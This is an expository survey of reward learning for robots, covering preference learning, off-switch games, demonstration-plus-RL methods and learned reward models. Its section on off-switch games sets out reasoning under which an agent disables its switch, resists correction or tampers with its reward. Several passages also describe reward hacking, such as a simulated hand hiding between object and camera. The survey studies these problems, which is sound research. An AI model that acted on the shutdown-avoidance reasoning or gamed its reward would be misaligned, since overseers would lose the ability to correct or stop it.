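where H is the entropy of the robot's probabilities for the true weights, which falls as the robot becomes more certain.

The mug robot's spill weight is somewhere between 1 and 2.7. If every weight in that range leads to the same route in a house, asking the household which route it prefers there won't narrow the range. A house where the route through the hall is 9.5 metres long and takes 19 seconds is much more useful, because the two routes tie at a weight of about 1.8, so either choice rules out about half the range.

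He and Dragan tested the system on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The car's reward had six weighted features. They compared the system's choices of environment with random choices and with choosing the most crowded environments. With simulated designers, whose true reward the researchers knew, the system's choices reduced regret fastest. Some of the useful environments looked easy, including a fairly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash.

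They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. There was no true reward this time, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Rewards designed with the system's environments led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also gave poor ratings to some drives that broke no rules, including several where the car narrowly avoided a collision. A team that searches for test cases by counting violations, which He and Dragan say is common in industry, would miss these drives.

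The method depends on having a good set of environments to search. If no simulated house contains a pram, the system can't propose an environment with one. It also has to solve a planning problem for every pair of candidate reward and environment, which is fast for a toy car but slow for a robot that needs RL to find each policy.

People can also correct a written reward by judging what the robot does with it. Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and add a correction learned from people's preferences between pairs of runs. They reason that a reward can produce terrible behaviour even if it is wrong about only a few steps. For example, the reward for the mug robot that pours coffee down the sink mainly needs a penalty for pouring. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method consistently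 did better than learning a whole reward from preferences, and it needed substantially fewer preferences.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

A robot can combine demonstrations with preferences without using a written reward. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes DemPref, the method from the Stanford study in which people struggled to steer a robot arm. A choice between two movements is more reliable than a demonstration but provides at most one bit of information. DemPref therefore uses demonstrations to find roughly the right region of possible rewards, and comparisons to search within it.

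The first stage is the form of IRL used in that study, with a setting for how far to trust the demonstrations. In the second stage, the robot shows two movements, A and B, with feature totals Φ(A) and Φ(B), and the person picks one. The method assumes that

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B))))

and updates the probability of each w after every answer. It chooses each pair so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining candidates as possible.

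In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons brought the learned weights as close to the true ones as 30 comparisons alone did in a driving task, 35 in a landing task and 20 in a reaching task with an arm. A single demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. In the reaching task, however, three demonstrations led to worse results than one, though better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations were harder to produce for the arm, so adding more demonstrations made the method more confident in the wrong region.

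The study with the real arm compared IRL, using five demonstrations, with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose those amounts because a simulated person would have taught the robot about equally well with either. Participants preferred the robot trained with DemPref (p = 0.02), probably because they had trouble with the controls, unlike the simulated person. They would also rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02), but they did not find it significantly easier. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the software to work out each new pair, or about 11 minutes over 15 comparisons.

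### Which question to ask, and when to stop

One participant also found it hard to see what the comparisons were about. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) traced this to how DemPref chose its questions. The method favoured pairs of movements where the robot couldn't predict which one the person would choose. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical movements is always among the best possible questions by this standard. In practice, the software tended to produce nearly identical pairs, like asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

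Their replacement subtracts the person's own uncertainty:

value of a question = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's expected uncertainty when answering

If the two movements are identical, the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the person's own uncertainty are both one bit, so the question provides no information. If half of the candidate rewards clearly favour A and the other half clearly favour B, the robot is still uncertain by one bit but the person isn't uncertain, so the question provides one bit of information.

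In simulations with 100 repetitions per task, the robot learned faster from the new questions in all four tasks. Bıyık and colleagues then gave people 15 questions of each kind in random order, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. The participants found the new questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the new questions. But Bıyık and colleagues cite later research suggesting that easy questions can make people think the robot has understood less than it has.

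The same work includes a theorem that collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. The argument is solid for a single question but less secure for a series, because the robot picks the best question at each step without planning later ones, and this doesn't always produce the best series. In simulation, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

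A second theorem gives a stopping rule, under which the robot asks no more questions once even the best one available would take more of a person's time than its information is worth. To use the rule, a designer has to express the value of that time in bits, which is an unfamiliar conversion.

### Why an uncertain robot might accept correction

All these methods except preference-based repair leave the robot with a range of possible rewards. This also matters for safety, because a robot unsure of its reward can have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed the simplest case. A robot has a plan whose value to a person is U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it continue or switch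 it off.

A person who never makes mistakes lets the plan go ahead only if U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or of switching off, and is strictly greater than both if U could be either positive or negative. The robot needs no drive to obey, because the person's decision gives it useful information about the goal it is trying to achieve.

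People make mistakes, which weakens the result. Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10, and compare a person who always decides correctly with one who decides wrongly 10% of the time.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

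When the robot is 60% certain, waiting is clearly best with either person, but at 95% it does better to bypass the less reliable person. A completely certain robot gains nothing from waiting, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable its off switch. People would sometimes want it to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

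Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result for a robot that learns a person's preferences with a machine-learning model. When the person sometimes errs, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if the model includes uncertainty.

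A person can also misjudge what the robot should do because they can't observe something relevant. Suppose the mug robot detects that someone has removed the door sill, but the household doesn't know. The household would stop the robot from taking the short route, although that route is now better. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the person and the robot observe different things, the best strategy sometimes includes avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate never lowers the value they can achieve together, but limited communication can make the robot defer less often.

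### When the true reward is not among the candidates

The most serious objection is that the robot's list of possible rewards may contain nothing close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that inverse reward design can't be expected to work in that case either. Suppose every candidate for the mug robot has terms for metres, seconds and millilitres, and none has a term for people. Someone presses stop because the robot is about to bump into a child. If the plan is good under every candidate, the software can only treat the press as a mistake, and after several such presses it may infer that this person makes a lot of mistakes. Its uncertainty about w doesn't help, because every candidate leaves out people.

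*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through an example in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the person knows. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it calculates 54 instead of −50. Both values it considers possible, 2 and 54, are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. The fact is unfavourable half the time, so 5% of all runs lose 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and no run can earn more than 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty calculation also rates switching off as worse.

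In Carey's example, hard-coding the robot to obey the switch helps. The person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the protection fails if the robot can take another path on which the switch doesn't work. Giving the robot extra reward for accepting shutdown is also fragile. If the bonus is too large, the robot seeks shutdown, and if it exactly makes up for the lost reward, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch will lead the robot to avoid it. Carey argues for the hard-coded switch because engineers would have to get only one small piece of software right, instead of the whole list of possible rewards and their probabilities.

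Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on an AI alignment website, describes a related problem that can arise without a bug. The off-switch game ends after one decision, and the switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could also learn by watching people could instead avoid being switched off, learn everything it can, and then act on the result. That might turn out well if the true reward is on its list of possible rewards. A robot that understood what people wanted would be right to ignore some of their mistakes, just as parents don't obey a toddler's every order. But if the true reward isn't on the list, the robot ends up confident in the wrong one and has the same reasons to resist correction as a robot with a fixed, wrong reward. The argument concerns a very capable system that can foresee all this, so it doesn't apply to a mug robot whose planner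 doesn't represent its own switch.

Recent proposals mostly try to make shutdown depend less on what the robot has learned. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can guarantee all the usual requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind. The environments in the proof let the robot switch itself off, for a reward of 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward to receive a very high one forever. The paper instead proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that no amount of delivered coffee can make up for interfering with the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the robot uncertain about what people want but requires its preferences about the task to be independent of those about shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points to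 a proposal by Thornley that needs no uncertainty about the reward. The robot would have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and so no reason to block the switch to get a longer one.

None of these designs and proofs includes a trial on a physical robot. Robots already in use rely on something closer to Carey's hard-coded switch, such as Crusher's emergency stop or ENPIRE's fixed limits on movement. A switch that cuts power to the motors works whatever reward the robot has learned, as long as someone notices the problem in time and can reach the switch.

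## Experiments that start from demonstrations and continue with reinforcement learning

A robot can also learn from both demonstrations and a written reward. The demonstrations provide a competent first policy or a style of movement, and a short reward or success signal lets the robot improve by practising.

A sparse reward is much more useful when the robot starts with a policy that already succeeds some of the time. If a policy cloned from the household's twenty trips delivers a full mug 60% of the time, the robot has both successes and failures to compare. Practice can also reduce compounding errors and let the robot improve on the recordings, for example by learning that it can take the corner faster without spilling.

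### Recorded movement as a style reward

Work on legged robots shows why a short reward often isn't enough by itself. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot using a reward with only two terms, one for matching a commanded speed and one for a commanded turning rate. The robot matched the speed very closely by vibrating its feet against the ground, so violently that the researchers didn't try the policy on a real machine.

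Engineers usually prevent such behaviour by adding terms. For comparison, Escontrela and colleagues used a hand-written reward by Rudin and colleagues, which has terms for speed and turning plus 13 for style. Twelve of these are penalties:

- for the body: bouncing, rotating and tilting
- for the joints: torque, acceleration, and exceeding the lower position limit, the upper position limit or the torque limit
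- for everything else: sudden changes of command, collisions, ending the run early and hard footfalls

The thirteenth rewards long steps. The weights on these terms range from 0.00000025 to 10.

An *adversarial motion prior* replaces the 13 terms with a *discriminator*, a neural network that learns to tell recorded movement from the robot's own. Escontrela and colleagues used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd that was pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, and converted the dog's movements into joint angles for the robot. Training then repeats four steps:

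1. The robot moves in simulation under its current policy.
2. The discriminator trains on pairs of consecutive states, with a target output of 1 for pairs from the dog and −1 for pairs from the robot.
3. The robot receives a style reward that depends on the discriminator's output D for its latest movement:

   style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

4. RL updates the policy to increase the return from 0.35 × task reward + 0.65 × style reward.

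A movement with D = 1 receives the full style reward of 1, one with D = 0 receives 0.75, and one with D = −1 receives 0.

The table compares the three rewards in simulation at four commanded speeds from 0.4 to 1.6 m/s. Energy use here is the motors' power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed.

| Style reward | Average speed error (m/s) | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 5.18–14.03 |
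| 13 hand-written terms | 0.06 | 1.37–1.54 |
| Learned from the dog | 0.06 | 0.93–1.12 |

With the learned style reward, the robot matched the commanded speed as well as it did with the 13 hand-written reward terms, and it used 21% to 32% less energy. On the real robot, the policy switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, although nobody had written a reward term for gait.

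The energy saving is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) argue in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* that energy use and natural-looking movement mostly reflect the recordings, so they are poor measures for comparing algorithms. Escontrela and colleagues themselves suggest that the robot inherited its efficiency from the dog. A recording of a limping dog would presumably have led to a less efficient robot. Their study also included only one hand-written reward, which came from another team's work.

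Li, Hutter and Krause compare discriminators with an older kind of reward that measures how far each joint and limb is from its position in the recording at the same moment. Their article is a survey, so its conclusions rest on their reading of other people's results. They find that the older reward reproduces fine detail well and lets an engineer easily see why a movement scored badly, but makes it hard for the robot to depart from the recording when the task requires it. A discriminator scores only short snippets, typically two to eight frames long, so the robot can combine them in new ways.

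That flexibility comes with less stable training. Early on, the robot's motions may differ so much from the dog's that the discriminator outputs −1 for all of them. By the formula above, the style reward is then 0 whether the robot falls over at once or nearly walks, so it gives the policy no guidance. The policy may also settle on one gait that reliably earns a high score, such as trotting, and never learn the others.

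The survey also argues that, contrary to common belief, designers who use a discriminator still have to choose features and weights. They choose the features when they decide which quantities the network receives. If it receives joint angles but not the tilt of the body, for example, it can't detect that the robot is leaning. The scale of each input also acts as a hidden weight, because the discriminator is more sensitive to inputs with larger values.

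### Corrections during practice

A robot arm that assembles parts usually needs to practise on the real objects, because contact between tight-fitting parts is hard to simulate. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this could take hours instead of weeks. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

1. A person steers the arm through successes and failures for about five minutes. This gives roughly 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which are used to train a success classifier.
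2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises, and the classifier gives a reward of 1 when it detects success and 0 otherwise. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from practice.
4. When the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from, the person takes over with a hand controller. The system adds these corrections to both sets of data.

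The person intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves. In the experiments, the rate of intervention eventually fell to zero.

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation on 12 tasks, with 100 test attempts each. For ten of the tasks, they trained the imitation policy with a version of DAgger in which a person takes over when the robot makes a mistake, using the same number of training episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. Corrections are impractical for the other two tasks, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so the team cloned 200 demonstrations for the pan task and 50 for the Jenga task.

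| Task | Practice time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Duration, imitation | Duration, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a USB cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
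| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Average of all 12 tasks | – | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

After 100 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, which would matter on a production line. But the gap between the methods is far too large to be due to chance, and extra demonstrations don't seem to close it. On the pan task, cloning succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

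Further tests on three tasks separated the effects of demonstrations and corrections. Without either, reinforcement learning never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded on every attempt at flipping the object, 48% of attempts at inserting the memory card and none at fitting the dashboard. With both, it always succeeded. Demonstrations were therefore enough for the short, fast flip, but learning to fit the dashboard also required a person to correct the robot when it went wrong.

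HIL-SERL's reward has no term for speed, yet the robot worked almost twice as fast as the imitation policies. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.99 per tenth of a second, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives after 9.6 seconds is worth 0.38 at the start of a run, while one that arrives after 5.4 seconds is worth 0.58. For the mug robot, γ would determine how much risk of failure to accept in order to finish sooner, much as w determines how much spilled coffee to accept.

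The method still requires a skilled operator. Luo and colleagues warn against regularly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot, because the learning algorithm then overestimates how good the robot's situation was. They also collected more classifier examples whenever the classifier mistook failure for success or the reverse.

Later systems apply the same idea to larger models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes ConRFT, which combines cloning with Q-learning, and HAPO, which uses human interventions to steer a general-purpose policy away from bad movements. It criticises such methods for using RL to learn the entire task instead of dividing it into stages, and for not explicitly handling changes in what the cameras see. Newer work, including *ReF-HIL* (2026), uses HIL-SERL as a baseline. *ReF-HIL* starts from 20 demonstrations on each of five real tasks and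 also relies on human corrections.

### Learning which actions helped

HIL-SERL's tasks mostly take a few seconds, and each has its own small policy. In *π∗0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence extended practice to tasks that take minutes, such as making espresso. They started from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The company had trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.

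*π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's summary of its own work, explains that demonstrations can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but rarely one that succeeds every time. In long tasks, it is also hard to identify which mistake caused a failure. If the robot grips an espresso machine's coffee holder at a bad angle, it may fail only later, when it tries to fit the holder into the machine. A reward given at the end doesn't show that the grip caused the failure.

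The company's method, RECAP, therefore trains a *value function*, a network that estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. It uses a reward that would suit almost any task:

- −1 for each step before the end
- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
- −C at the end of a failed attempt, where C is a large number

People decide whether each attempt succeeded. The *advantage* of an action then measures whether it went better than expected:

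advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value after them − value now

Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 more steps, a value of −1,000. If the robot gets a good grip and the prediction 50 steps later is 900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50. If it fumbles and the prediction after those 50 steps is 1,100, the advantage is −150.

The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each with a text label that marks its advantage as positive or negative. Corrections from human operators always get the positive label, on the assumption that the operators are competent. At run time, the robot always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went well in the past.

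The team trained the model on demonstrations of each task, then let it practise for one or two rounds. The last column compares successes per hour after practice with the rate before it.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Change in successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 600 | 0 | About 1.5 times |
| Fold 11 types of laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 | More than 2 times |
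| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | More than 2 times |
| Assemble packaging boxes | 600 s | 1,200 | 720 | About 2 times |

If no practice attempt ran past the time limit used in the tests, the espresso data comes to at most 47 hours, far less than the original training data. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which the team tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Practice cut failures by about half or more on the laundry and espresso tasks. For T-shirts and shorts, success was already close to its maximum before practice, so most of the gain was in speed. Box assembly got slower after the first round of practice and improved only after the second.

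The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. These runs are good evidence that the system can work outside a brief laboratory test, but the team chose which runs to present and didn't repeat them with the policy trained only on demonstrations.

Amin and colleagues also tested whether practice could remove a specific fault. The robot had often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. They present this as the result of RL alone, without human corrections. However, their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from people showing the robot what to do.

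People decide what counts as success in both training and testing. In the tests, raters scored several aspects of each attempt, and the team combined their scores into one label. An espresso attempt counted as a failure if the robot spilled any coffee, so nobody had to choose a penalty for each millilitre spilled. But if a few drops and a large spill get the same label, the robot treats them as equally bad. And if the people who label the training attempts overlook a fault, raters who apply the same standard will probably overlook it in the tests too.

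The reward also trades failures against time, at a rate set by C. With C at 10,000, an action that raises the chance of failure by one percentage point is worthwhile if it saves more than roughly 100 steps. The team made a similar choice when it decided how many actions to label as positive. It usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data qualified. For T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations produced reliable but slow folding, it labelled only about 10% as positive, which favoured the fastest progress.

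### Dense rewards from a success signal

RECAP estimates progress from the time remaining. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, instead compare the robot's successful attempts with its failures. Their method trains a discriminator like the one in adversarial motion priors, except that the examples to imitate are the robot's own successes. For an action a in situation s, the reward is

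r(s, a) = success + λ × log(frequency in successes / frequency in failures)

where "success" is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A cap stops the logarithm from becoming extreme. If 30% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones include a certain grip, for example, the logarithm is about 1.1, and with λ = 0.1 the robot earns a bonus of 0.11 for using it. If the percentages are the other way round, it loses 0.11. The robot keeps adding new attempts to both groups as it practises.

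This bonus isn't a difference of potentials, so the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell doesn't cover it. Tsao and colleagues instead proved that if the same action in the same situation always has the same result, any policy that is optimal with the bonus also has the highest possible chance of success.

The reason is roughly as follows. A run may start out like a recorded success but then fail. After the last step it shares with any recorded success, each step earns the lowest possible bonus, because no successful run went that way. If the robot had repeated the recorded success from that shared step, it would have earned at least as much bonus on every step, plus 1 for completing the task.

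This argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. If the mug robot races over the door sill and happens to arrive with a full mug, its reckless driving counts as part of a success, even if the same driving would spill the coffee on most trips. Repeated failures would reduce the bonus, but the theorem no longer rules out a bad final policy.

The method mostly helped the robot learn faster. Tsao and colleagues started with policies trained on demonstrations and improved them with RL. On four simulated tasks with an earlier Physical Intelligence model, the robot needed about half as many steps to reach 90% success as it did with the success signal alone. On three simulated tasks of moving objects into a cabinet, it quickly reached about 90%, while the other rewards they tried produced no improvement.

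They also tested a real arm on three tasks: putting a toy corn cob in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. A person signalled when the arm succeeded. The arm reached more than 80% success on each task, but when trained with the success signal alone, it did not improve on the first two. Each success rate comes from only 20 attempts, so an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%.

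On two simple simulated tasks, where the robot started from scratch with 200 demonstrations, the success signal gave the method no advantage over an older one that rewards only resemblance to the demonstrations. Tsao and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot almost never succeeds early on, so the two methods' discriminators train on nearly the same examples.

The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training a policy against a fixed learned reward increased both task success and how often the robot handled the wrong object. Tsao and colleagues' discriminator is less prone to this problem because it keeps training on the policy's latest failures, but only if someone labels them as failures.

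### A safety reward for rare driving scenes

Driving differs from assembly in that recordings of competent behaviour are plentiful, but few of them show dangerous situations. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tried to fill this gap at Waymo, a self-driving car company. They had more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second scenes, and added a reward with only two terms:

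- *Collision:* 0 if the nearest vehicle is at least a metre away, falling to −1 at contact
- *Leaving the road:* 0 if the car is at least a metre inside the edge of the road, −1 at the edge and −2 a metre beyond it

Training maximises

expected return + λ × average log-probability of the human driver's actions

where λ sets the weight on imitation. In ordinary scenes, there are many human actions to copy. In unusual ones, where the recordings offer little guidance, the safety reward has more influence.

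This reward would be a poor description of driving by itself. It is never positive, so a parked car with a metre of space around it gets the highest possible return. The car learns to move through imitation instead. Most of the rewards in Knox and colleagues' audit had the opposite fault and ranked a crash above staying parked.

To find difficult scenes, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's existing planners would crash or nearly crash. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure means colliding or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver's.

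| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, full test set | Progress, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and safety reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, adding the safety reward cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitation method and by more than half compared with cloning. On the full test set, the combined policy did not outperform the better imitation method. The combined policy failed slightly less often in the hardest scenes than on the full set, which may be because the two test sets came from different periods.

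Part of the extra safety may have come from driving shorter distances. The car covered 88% of the human driver's distance with the combined reward and 71% with the safety reward alone. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe, but a large one led to more failures.

The simulation makes slow driving look both worse and better than it is. Other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so they couldn't brake for a car that drove more slowly than the original. In 15 of a sample of 40 failures with the combined reward, the car departed from the recording and another vehicle then hit it, compared with 6 of 40 for the better imitation method. Real drivers would have avoided some of these collisions. But a ten-second scene doesn't show how a hesitant car disrupts the traffic behind it.

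In the same samples, the policy trained with the combined reward had fewer failures from clipping objects than the imitation policy (8 against 16) and fewer from leaving the road (2 against 8). But 7 of its failures involved moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none for imitation. The reward had no term for lane rules, and training for safety apparently weakened some of the habits that the policy had learned from human drivers.

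### What people still choose

All these systems replace a long reward with a shorter one, but each still depends on decisions by its designers and operators.

| System | Source of the reward | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial motion priors | Formula for speed and turning, plus a discriminator | Recordings, discriminator inputs and their scale, weights on task and style |
| HIL-SERL | Classifier trained on people's examples | Camera views, classifier examples, penalty for unnecessary gripper movements, discount factor, when to intervene |
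| RECAP | People's labels for each attempt | Definition of success, cost of failure, share of actions labelled positive, when to intervene |
| Success Visitation Matching | Success signal from a person or simulator, plus a discriminator | Definition of success, size and cap of the bonus |
| Waymo's driving policy | Formula for distances to vehicles and the road edge | Safety distances, weights on the two terms, weight on imitation, mix of training scenes |

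Some of these choices are easier than writing a full reward. Most people can tell whether a shirt is folded properly, but few could choose a weight for joint acceleration. The weight that balances imitation against reward is harder to choose because it has no obvious meaning outside the training procedure. Lu and colleagues had to find a good value by trial and error, which they list as a limitation.

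Amin and colleagues still needed people to label attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene, and this work grows with every task. A reward function takes time to write but can then score a million simulated attempts with almost no extra effort. The studies count reward terms, practice hours or attempts, so unlike the Crusher trials for overhead maps, they don't establish whether the combined methods save labour overall.

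## Tests of learned reward models before and after a policy is trained on them

HIL-SERL and RECAP need people to supply examples or labels for every new task. A learned reward model that could score any task from a video and an instruction would remove most of that labour. Before training a policy on such a model, researchers can compare its scores with human judgements or known outcomes. After training, they can measure what the robot does, which sometimes reveals problems that the comparison missed.

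The first well-known learned rewards of this kind covered one task each. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained reward models on people's choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a simulated figure learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick by hand and got a less elegant flip.

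The same project produced the simulated hand that appeared to grasp an object but was only between the object and the camera. A general reward model also bases its scores on camera images, and usually nobody checks those scores.

### Scoring many tasks with one model

A recent example is *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a reward model built from a vision-language model. It takes an instruction and a series of frames, and after each frame it estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the robot has succeeded. It was trained on more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. Robometer is meant to score tasks for which it has no examples, whereas Physical Intelligence trained the value function in π\*0.6 partly on labelled attempts at the task being scored.

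Nobody has labelled the progress in a million recordings frame by frame. For successful demonstrations, the training procedure uses the clock instead:

target at frame t = t / T

where T is the number of frames. In a 14-second trip with the mug, the frame at 7 seconds has a target of 0.5 and the last frame has a target of 1. This is roughly right when everything goes well. But a network could fit the targets by estimating how much time has passed, without checking where the mug is. Suppose the robot drops the mug after 10 seconds and carries on to the table with an empty gripper. A score that followed the clock would keep rising, from 0.71 to 1.

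Robometer's developers therefore added comparisons between pairs of videos, in which the model has to pick the better one:

- a success and a failure at the same task
- videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them (the other video also gets a progress target of 0)
- a success and a copy that runs partly backwards, with falling targets for the reversed part

They tested the reward model on recordings from settings absent from the training data, some with unfamiliar robots. For each task, they compared the order of the model's final scores with the true order of failed, partly successful and successful runs. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.31 with progress targets alone, 0.54 with comparisons, and 0.64 when the training data also included failed runs.

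Robometer's scores were good enough to train a policy on. A real robot arm started with a general-purpose policy that succeeded in 20% of trials, and after at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's reward it succeeded in 85%. With RoboReward, an earlier model that grades a run from 1 to 5, it reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the gain from 20% to 85% is too large to be chance.

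*RoboReward* (2026) reports that reward models with more accurate scores led to better policies, both in simulation and on real robots. It concludes that progress on its benchmark is a meaningful proxy for usefulness. If so, the benchmark would be a convenient test, since scoring a fixed set of videos takes far less work than training a policy.

### Agreement with human judges

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared how three reward models and human evaluators ranked videos of robot runs. ReWiND learns from demonstrations and altered copies of them, GVL prompts a general vision-language model (here GPT-5), and Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained on progress labels. The videos came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators run policies on real robots and score each run from 0 to 100. For each pair of runs of the same task that had different human scores,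 Tian and colleagues checked whether the reward model ranked the two runs in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking up and placing objects. It fell to the low to mid 0.60s for pouring and for turning objects round. It was between 0.52 and 0.62 for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, which is little better than guessing.

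Most of the models' errors were scores that were too high. In a separate recording, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models still gave it high scores. In another video, a robot poured some of the nuts beside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

The way Tian and colleagues scored the models may account for some of the disagreement. They added up the scores for all the frames in a run, so a slow run could get a higher total than a quick one that ended equally well. But this wouldn't explain why the scores stayed high after a collision.

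They also answer the objection that cameras are the real problem because video contains no information about force or touch. They reply that people judge these runs accurately without force or touch sensors. This is a fair point about force, but a weaker one about vision if the evaluators could watch the robot itself from a better angle than the camera's.

### Finished runs, setbacks and hidden views

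RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark in the survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues, measures separately several abilities that a single accuracy figure would combine. It has 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks under learned policies, with natural failures. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or lost, and whether each camera showed enough to tell. The study tested 27 evaluators, both robot-specific and general-purpose models.

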